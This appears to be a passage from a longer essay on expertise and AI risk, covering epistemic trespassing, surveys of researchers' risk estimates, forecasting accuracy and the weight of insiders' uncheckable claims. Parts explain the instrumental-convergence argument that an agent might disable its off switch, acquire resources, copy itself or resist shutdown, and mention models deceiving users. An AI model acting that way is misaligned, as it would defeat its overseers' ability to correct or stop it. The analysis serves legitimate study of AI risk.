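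Some questions belong to several fields at once, such as what killed the dinosaurs, which interests geologists, climate scientists and others. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, and AI risk is plainly one of them. He argues that experts who realise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have reason to be less confident in their answer, unless they can give one of the following defences:

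- The other field has nothing relevant to offer.
- Their own evidence settles the question by itself.
- Their skills carry over to the other field.

Whether AI is safe depends on the trained model and on what people do with it, so the basic equations alone cannot settle the question. By contrast, the physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere could fairly claim that their evidence settled their question, because no political or economic fact could have changed the answer.

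The claim that skills carry over is more promising. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, which appeared slightly out of place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about this bending needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. A machine-learning researcher's training in statistics may similarly help her read a study of recruitment. But that training does not give her the evidence she needs, and she may not know which studies exist.

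Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, calls Ballantyne's paper basically a long argument that people should stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a serious problem for AI risk, where a group could protect its influence by declaring everyone else a trespasser. But Smith's summary is a little unfair, because Ballantyne thinks it can be fine to investigate another field's questions, and he recommends learning that field or making conditional claims. For example, a machine-learning researcher can say that a certain model will probably cheat on some tasks if companies release it without further testing, and leave it to others to say whether companies will do so. Carlsmith's layout helps with this because each probability assumes the earlier premises, so different people could estimate different probabilities.

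The philosophers Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a trespasser needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the existing debates very seriously. Someone who dismisses AI risk without reading the arguments for it doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does someone who predicts the collapse of institutions without asking anyone who studies them.

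### Who are the experts?

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious candidates to judge AI risk because they know how developers train and test models and are often the first to see a new ability or fault. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, objects that most of them are the "wrong experts" because they specialise in something like computer vision and have not studied how systems might become dangerous. He writes that a person who knows everything about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that researchers' careers and share options depend on AI development continuing, and compares the industry's position with that of tobacco companies.

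Yampolskiy would rather listen to safety researchers, as patients listen to oncologists about cancer. But oncologists have seen how treatments turned out in many patients, while nobody has observed an AI takeover. He also appeals to a broad consensus in the AI safety community, which is weak evidence because people who are already worried are more likely to join that community. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments for AI risk and 100 find them convincing. If 40 percent of the convinced and 2 percent of the others become safety researchers, the field will have 58 members, 40 of them convinced. That is 69 percent of the field, compared with 10 percent of everyone who studied the arguments.

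Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he is too. This does not show that they are wrong, and some of them know things that almost nobody else does. Selection can also make AI developers less concerned as a group, because a person who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it. The number of concerned people in either group is therefore weak evidence about the risk, and surveys of researchers' opinions need the same caution.

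In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Who are the real AI experts?*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested looking beyond AI specialists. He pointed to national security specialists, who regularly deal with serious dangers and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society, and said he had not seen many of them resign to warn the public about AI. Cowen expects AI to be manageable because decentralised societies are fairly robust and have survived major technological upheavals. He distrusts any argument that would also have held back the printing press or electricity.

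Cowen is right that this kind of knowledge bears on whether people could contain the damage, where small changes in Carlsmith's figures matter a great deal. But the specialists' silence in 2023 is weak evidence, since many of them may not have examined the question. The historical record also helps only if AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter. Earlier technologies such as the printing press could not look for ways around their instructions, and whether an AI system can do so on a dangerous scale is partly a technical question. Cowen acknowledges the difficulty. He says that people's views on AI usually rest on their prior beliefs about the world, and asks who has the expertise to judge which of those beliefs are realistic.

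The case of the Cumbrian farmers suggests that people who live with the effects of AI systems also have relevant knowledge. A recruiter who uses a ranking tool every day may notice that it rejects good candidates, and the workers in Kenya who grade model outputs know how carefully anyone can do that job at the speed and pay they are given. Collins and Evans would count such people as experts if their experience gave them specialist knowledge, but they would not count everyone a system affects. A woman whom the hiring system turned down has a right to complain and to vote for stricter laws, but she can't learn from one rejection that it interviews 20 percent of men and 13 percent of women. And nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI.

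Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he wrote *AI Timelines*, thinks that no field of experts exists yet for the question of when AI might transform the world. Answering it means using neuroscience to compare AI models with brains, using economic history to estimate whether economic growth could explode, and finding out how wrong past predictions about AI were. He warns against relying only on AI researchers, who know part of the answer, because building AI systems is a different activity from forecasting. He compares doing so to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

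Karnofsky grants that the discussion is small, homogeneous and insular, but he thinks that waiting decades for a mature field of experts could be disastrous if the danger arrives first. Collins and Evans make a related point about public decisions in general, which politicians usually have to make before scientists agree. Open Philanthropy tried to fill the gap by asking outside specialists to review its reports, so economists reviewed the one on growth and machine-learning researchers reviewed the one on the cost of training. Karnofsky says that his view survived the reviews. That is some evidence for it, although his own organisation commissioned them, and he admits that the best critics may have found the whole idea too silly to engage with. Parts of the missing field have appeared since, such as METR's measurements of what AI agents can do.

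### How much technical knowledge is enough?

Even someone who relies on others for the technical premises needs to know enough to understand what they say. A modest amount of technical knowledge prevents several mistakes, some of which make AI seem safer than it is and others more dangerous.

| Mistake | Correction | Effect on the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer can find the faulty line of code and delete it | The behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote, and often nobody knows which of them to change | Too calm |
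| A company can always stop a dangerous model by turning off its own computers | The weights are a file, so a copy can run elsewhere | Too calm |
| A chatbot that says it wants to escape has revealed a plan | Models learn to write about themselves partly from human writing, so a plan needs other evidence | Too alarmed |
| A chatbot rewrites itself during every conversation | The weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, although the software may save notes | Too alarmed |
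| One good or bad answer shows how a model will behave | The program picks words partly at random, and a small change in the question can change the answer | Either |

None of these corrections requires calculus. In an online discussion about what people need in order to grasp AI risk, one participant suggested a knowledge of programming and computer science, but not of AI. That seems more than necessary, since someone can understand that the weights are a file without being able to program. It also seems insufficient, since an experienced programmer may be especially likely to look for a faulty line of code when a model misbehaves. A better minimum is the ability to say whether a claim is about the network, the trained model or the agent, and what result would show that the claim was false.

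A sceptic in the same discussion, who could write simple programs but had not studied machine learning, made a good objection. He said that if he dismissed the danger only because he lacked technical education, people should be answering him with technical reasons he could not follow. Instead, they gave him informal arguments, which he found completely unconvincing, and what he called half-baked science fiction.

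A technical reason can be easy to follow. The boys in Cincinnati did not need the equations of optics to aim better. But many arguments about AI risk concern incentives and institutions, and for those the sceptic was right. If he is mistaken about how companies compete, a course in linear algebra will not correct the mistake, and he should not have to take one before he is allowed an opinion.

His challenge applies equally to people who offer reassurance. Someone who says the public would stop worrying if it understood the mathematics should be able to name the premise that the mathematics refutes and explain how. In the greenhouse heater example, one line of arithmetic was enough to show this.

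## Do people who know more machine learning judge the risk differently, or better?

Learning a lot about machine learning can change someone's view of its dangers without making that view more accurate. Surveys can show whether specialists answer differently from other people, but showing that their answers are better requires comparing them with what happened. That is hard to do for the risk most of these studies ask about, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

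Specialists disagree with one another. Severin Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, known in slang as P(doom), at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the research on the network that adds by going round a circle, says at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. The last two figures come from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and included too many safety staff. All four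 men know the basic equations, so knowing them can't explain the disagreement.

### A survey of 111 specialists

Field wanted to know what does divide them. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most on his list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He added about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. Everyone had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average ratings for six of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

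| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
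| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ from the other two groups, but more on some statements than on others. All three groups lean slightly towards thinking that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differ much more on whether people could turn such systems off and whether present methods lead to AGI.

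The safety group was tiny. Field reports that 66.3 percent of respondents were academics, 16.3 percent worked in industry and 9.3 percent in safety, which fits 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86 rather than 111, because some respondents dropped out. The safety group's averages are all whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from seven people. This group and the academics differed by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated. With groups of this size and answers this varied, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.5, so luck is a poor explanation. But most of the seven came from a single fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so it isn't surprising that they took the risks seriously. The gap of 0.3 between academics and industry is smaller than chance would typically produce, so it isn't evidence that people in industry are less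 worried.

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, especially harder ones such as "Markov random fields", a way of modelling how neighbouring variables depend on each other. Two fifths of all respondents had at most heard of these. The result is weak evidence that deeper technical knowledge makes people less worried, because it rests on a handful of people and Markov random fields play little part in today's language models. Because Field left out people with no training in machine learning, his survey also can't show how learning the basic equations affects people's opinions.

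### Does familiarity cause concern?

The most interesting term on Field's list is "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. Suppose people switch off one agent in ten before it finishes its task. An agent that disables the switch raises its chance of finishing from 90 to 100 percent, whether the task is to prove a theorem or to sell shoes. Money and computing power also help with almost any task. This is one reason people like Soares expect a very capable system to resist control even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions for their effect on a goal, and that disabling the switch doesn't conflict with that goal. It doesn't show that training produces such agents.

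Field's abstract understates how many specialists had heard of the idea. He writes there that only 21 percent had, but his detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably more, since some of the 63 percent had too.

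People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Some other differences look bigger. Of the people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

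Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if worried people sought out the literature. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of immunology are probably more likely to trust vaccines, so the correlation doesn't show which body of literature is right.

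The eight safety researchers may also account for almost all of the correlation. Suppose they averaged 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged 1 (both figures are invented), and that familiarity had nothing to do with opinion within either group. The difference in opinion between the groups would still produce a correlation of about −0.2. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

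He did test cause and effect in one experiment, which randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about losing control of AI, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the choice of reading made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but it is weak because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them barely knew the term for the argument that predicts this.

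### Larger surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published in at least one of six leading conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

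Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the question was framed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the survey randomly gave people one of three versions, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that the median answer to each was 5 or 10 percent. Everyone who completed the survey also answered a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one wording, but it doesn't answer the deeper complaint that asking researchers for such a number assumes they have some way of knowing it.

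AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in the same venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate for the same catastrophe had risen to 10 percent. The mean was higher, at 18 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

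With so few replies, the result depends on who answered. For example, if 30 percent of all researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 15 percent of them replied but only 8 percent of the others did, the concerned group would make up 45 percent of the answers. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. According to Portfolio, the survey also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

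The respondents' other forecasts are a reason not to treat these probabilities as measurements. The respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50 percent chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. If rewording a question can move a forecast by half a century, it would be rash to read much into the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

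For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI online to take a survey. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The response rate they report, 7.6 percent, includes everyone who started the survey. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk.

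O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers regard AI as a more normal technology than the public debate suggests. That may be right, but the 3.4 percent figure undercounts those who worry about losing control. The team coded "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. Together the three come to at most 8.4 percent, since one answer could receive several codes. Some respondents who mentioned malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes, such as an engineered virus.

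The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A person can believe there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe someday and still worry more about fake videos before the next election. When AI Impacts asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 percent of respondents found the spread of false information through AI substantially or extremely concerning, while only 46 percent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Misinformation therefore ranked well ahead of rogue AI in both surveys, though 46 percent is still a sizable minority.

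A high probability of "catastrophe" can also come from a low threshold for what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things continued as usual. But the examples of such outcomes included financial losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

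Data on more recent opinions is scarce. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' survey almost two years earlier, 34 percent preferred slower progress. Even if the questions and samples were comparable, a survey of 103 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the difference isn't evidence that researchers have become more cautious.

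### Researchers and the public

Comparing researchers with the public comes closer to showing whether people with technical knowledge hold different views. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published such a comparison in 2025, which included 1,013 AI experts. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, both groups wanted more regulation.

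The UCL team found a similar gap when it compared its researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. So the researchers differed from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI. The team also describes a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

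Knowledge may explain the researchers' optimism, but they also chose to work on AI, and many depend on it for their income. Four fifths of the UCL sample were men, and the researchers came from 92 countries, while the comparison group was British. A better test would follow students through a machine learning course and compare them with similar students who took a different course.

The researchers' comments show both attitudes that divided the panel at the Asimov debate. One researcher was most worried that people fail to see that AI is only "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another worried that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework" for what happens inside it. The two presumably know much the same mathematics. A better predictor of researchers' worries was whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5 percent worried most about existential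 risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who did not were much more likely to worry about hype. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In Field's survey, by contrast, the people who wanted AGI soonest tended to worry least.

### Whose forecasts were more accurate?

The UCL team says in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of the researchers' opinions did not lie in their predictive power. Judging predictive power requires looking at forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

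The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, collected many such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks to humanity this century and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even without the most extreme 5 percent at each end, and without seven people who answered exactly zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

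The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and the institute has since scored the answers. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median AI specialist said 8.6 percent and the median superforecaster 2.3 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025, so the specialists' median forecast scores (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' scores 0.95. Both are much worse than 0.25, though the specialists' score is slightly better.

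The specialists also gave higher probabilities to the progress AI made on several other tests. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models explains all of these results, so they are closer to one success than to several. Across all the subjects the institute could score by 2025, including ones unrelated to AI, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the chance of extinction.

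The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and it published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in the forecasts. Suppose one expert says 10, give or take 5, and another says 20, give or take 5. The experts' uncertainty contributes 5² = 25 to the variance, and the distance of their forecasts from the average of 15 contributes another 25, so the combined spread is √50, or about 7. Someone who consults only one expert will therefore tend to be too confident, even if that expert is honest about the uncertainty.

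In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives the median answers from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

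| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means it doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts' answer of 2030 implies that they expected a considerable slowdown. The superforecasters expected a smaller one. In another report that year, the institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which counts against the view that expertise makes people good at forecasting AI. But the public, with less technical knowledge, expected even slower progress than the experts, and Portfolio reports that this was true of 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. So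 technical knowledge seems to help on this kind of question, although superforecasters without it can do as well or better.

### From near questions to catastrophe

Someone who predicts AI's progress well may still judge the risk of extinction badly. Progress does affect the risk, so a superforecaster whose low estimate depended on AI advancing slowly ought to raise it. But in Carlsmith's calculation, becoming certain that the dangerous systems will be built raises the total risk only from 5 to 8 percent, if his other figures stay the same. They might not, since faster progress would leave less time for safety research and for laws. A record of good forecasts about mathematics competitions doesn't show that someone can judge how much less time there would be, or whether it would matter.

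Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. Suppose someone is undecided between the specialists' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and the year 2100 arrives with humanity intact. The specialists had given this outcome a probability of 97 percent and the superforecasters 99.62 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

so someone who began by giving the two estimates equal odds should end at about 51 to 49 in favour of the superforecasters. Almost eighty years of survival would barely distinguish them. Extinction would favour the specialists by about eight to one, but there would be nobody left to work this out.

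Forecasters can test small probabilities when they have many similar cases, as weather forecasters do. If it rains on about 3 of the 100 days for which they forecast a 3 percent chance, those forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasts of human extinction by AI can't be checked this way, because there are no earlier cases. Smaller disasters would provide some evidence, as would AI agents that resist being switched off in realistic tests. Someone who had predicted these events would deserve more trust about the steps that lead to them, but not about whether governments could contain the damage.

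### Facts, forecasts or values

If specialists disagree because some lack certain facts, more technical knowledge should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in 2023, when 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent about two months reading and discussing the risk. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. So the disagreement wasn't simply due to either side being unaware of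 the other's arguments, and both sides expected most of it to remain after they had seen the evidence of the next few years.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from AI research and the technology industry. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and compare each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. In 82 percent of more than 9,000 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers traced each contradiction to its roots, the disagreements that would remain if the guests settled all the others. The table compares these roots with the premises the guests used.

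| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The guests talked a lot about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failures of a bad one.

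These results come from podcast guests, who are not a random sample of experts. Language models did the sorting, although two people checked the arguments extracted from thirty speakers. It can also be hard to separate factual claims from causal ones. For example, one common optimistic argument is that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it did not evolve. Koçak and colleagues treat this as a causal mechanism, but whether training produces such drives is partly a technical question, which interpretability research or better tests of agents might one day answer. So the small share of factual disagreements doesn't mean that technical knowledge is useless.

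Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people and institutions will react. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a largely political disagreement among panellists over Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some took the decision as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability, and expected governments to restrict such models early. Others thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and expected restrictions to come late.

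Values played a larger part when the podcast guests discussed AI companions. One guest may accept that a chatbot makes lonely people feel better, while another denies that this is the kind of connection people need. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, but people can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for new medicines or greater wealth. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent. Thirty-four percent of researchers said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progressed faster, and another 34 percent said they would be if it progressed more slowly.

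## What is a claim worth when it rests on knowledge the audience cannot check?

At the Asimov debate, Nate Soares doubted that telling a model to do all the steps would always stop it from deceiving its users. Eric Schmidt answered, "It will, trust me." Soares replied, "You can trust them or you can check." According to the AMNH transcript, Schmidt then moved on to whether such systems are intelligent, and nobody suggested how to check.

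Anyone with a subscription to a programming agent could easily have tested this by giving it 100 tasks, telling it each time to do all the steps, and counting how often it didn't. But earlier in the evening Schmidt had said that the AI companies were well aware of the dangers, and that "I know this because I work with them". He may have been right, but this was an uncheckable claim, one that rests on knowledge the audience cannot inspect because it is too technical, private or secret.

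### Four kinds of uncheckable claim

Some speakers suggest that the audience would agree if it understood the mathematics. Rush came close to this when she gave the equation as her reason for calm, although she did not claim to be certain. Alarmed people who discuss how much programming someone needs to know to understand AI risk seem to assume that anyone who stays calm doesn't understand it. But the basic equations are public, so an audience that can't follow them can ask someone who can. Two physicists repeated the calculation about igniting the atmosphere more than thirty years after the original.

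Other speakers appeal to what people inside the laboratories have seen. Schmidt did this to reassure, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does it to alarm, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people with inside information were already "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim. Insiders do see more than the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November.

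Insiders can also misjudge what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's evaluators, who had access to internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but someone who heard only the first would get a very different impression of the company's pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees gave the answers little thought and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

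A third claim is that the details are too dangerous to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and outsiders could not settle the argument without the model. OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its fears about that model now look exaggerated, although it had said from the start that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

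Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model put the public in a similar position. A company that considers a model too good at hacking to release can hardly prove it by publishing the attacks. The same difficulty arises when a company says that its safeguards work but that describing them would help attackers.

Finally, the evidence may be commercially or officially secret. Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed much of the evidence from the published results. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the material was commercially sensitive and that it might show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each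 influenced the decision.

In late 2026, three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes, and eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The government may have been keeping back evidence, but it isn't clear how much, if any. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz put off his analysis until the situation was clearer but advised readers to upgrade anyway. His advice is sensible because better encryption is worth having even if the alarm turns out to be false. People need much stronger evidence before they act on a warning they can't check if doing so would be expensive or hard to reverse.

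### The courtier's reply

People who tell the public to defer to technical knowledge are sometimes accused of making the "courtier's reply". The biologist PZ Myers coined the name after critics of Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* complained that Dawkins had not studied theology. The name alludes to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which swindlers sell an emperor clothes that don't exist and a child points out that he is naked. Myers imagined a courtier who refuses to listen to Dawkins until Dawkins can "tell the difference between a ruffled flounce and a puffy pantaloon", as quoted in the wiki article *Courtier's Reply*.

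The joke about the emperor's new clothes works because everyone in the street can see that he is naked. Nobody can see whether an AI system is dangerous just by looking at it, so neither side can claim to be the child who points out the obvious. A blog post called *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) suggests that it is more useful to ask whether the knowledge a critic lacks is relevant to the critic's reasons.

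Suppose a critic argues that companies will neglect safety because they are racing one another. Telling her to study linear algebra first is a courtier's reply, because linear algebra has no bearing on how companies compete. But if she argues that engineers can find and delete the line of code that makes a model lie, it is fair to say she doesn't know enough, because there is no such line. That correction takes one sentence, and once she has heard it, she no longer has to take anyone's word that she was missing something. Someone who dismisses a critic but can't name the mistaken premise is probably making the courtier's reply.

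The test also applies to people who tell sceptics to read the AI safety literature. Suppose a sceptic says that no AI will resist being switched off because nobody will program it to want to survive. The literature contains the counterargument that an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off. The sceptic may reject that argument, but he should know about it. If he objects instead that governments would step in long before a catastrophe, the same reading may not help him much.

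The writer Luke Muehlhauser, quoted on the Secular Frontier page *PZ Myers*, distinguishes the courtier's reply from the legitimate complaint that a critic has attacked a view the speaker doesn't hold. Soares could fairly make that complaint when Tyson asked Rush whether there was "evil math" in AI, because Soares feared indifference, not evil. Myers himself was later accused, in the blog post *This One Goes to Eleven, PZ Myers, and Other Punch Lines*, of criticising evolutionary psychology while "innocent of any knowledge of the field". That complaint was also fair if he misdescribed what the field claims.

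### How much should an insider's word count?

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for a statement that people accept on someone's word. It is good evidence if the speaker would be much more likely to make the statement when it is true than when it is false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems, or 10 percent, are dangerous. If safety staff would raise the alarm over 80 percent of the dangerous systems and 40 percent of the safe ones, they would raise it over 80 dangerous systems and 360 safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous after an alarm is therefore 80 out of 440, or about 18 percent. If executives would offer reassurance for 70 percent of the dangerous systems and 90 percent of the safe ones, they would offer it for 70 dangerous systems and 810 safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous after a reassurance is therefore 70 out of 880, or about 8 percent.

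The general formula, with D for "the system is dangerous" and S for "the insider makes this statement", is

P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) / [P(S given D) × P(D) + P(S given not D) × P(not D)]

These numbers are invented, but they show how testimony can provide some evidence, though not much. Someone who hears both the alarm and the reassurance should end up at about 15 percent, if the two groups form their opinions independently.

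Incentives affect the rates. An executive who wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe whether or not it is. If she would call it safe equally often either way, her reassurance would leave the chance of danger at 10 percent. People can also profit from raising alarm, which makes false alarms more common. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, campaign groups need donations, and evaluators get more work when people are worried.

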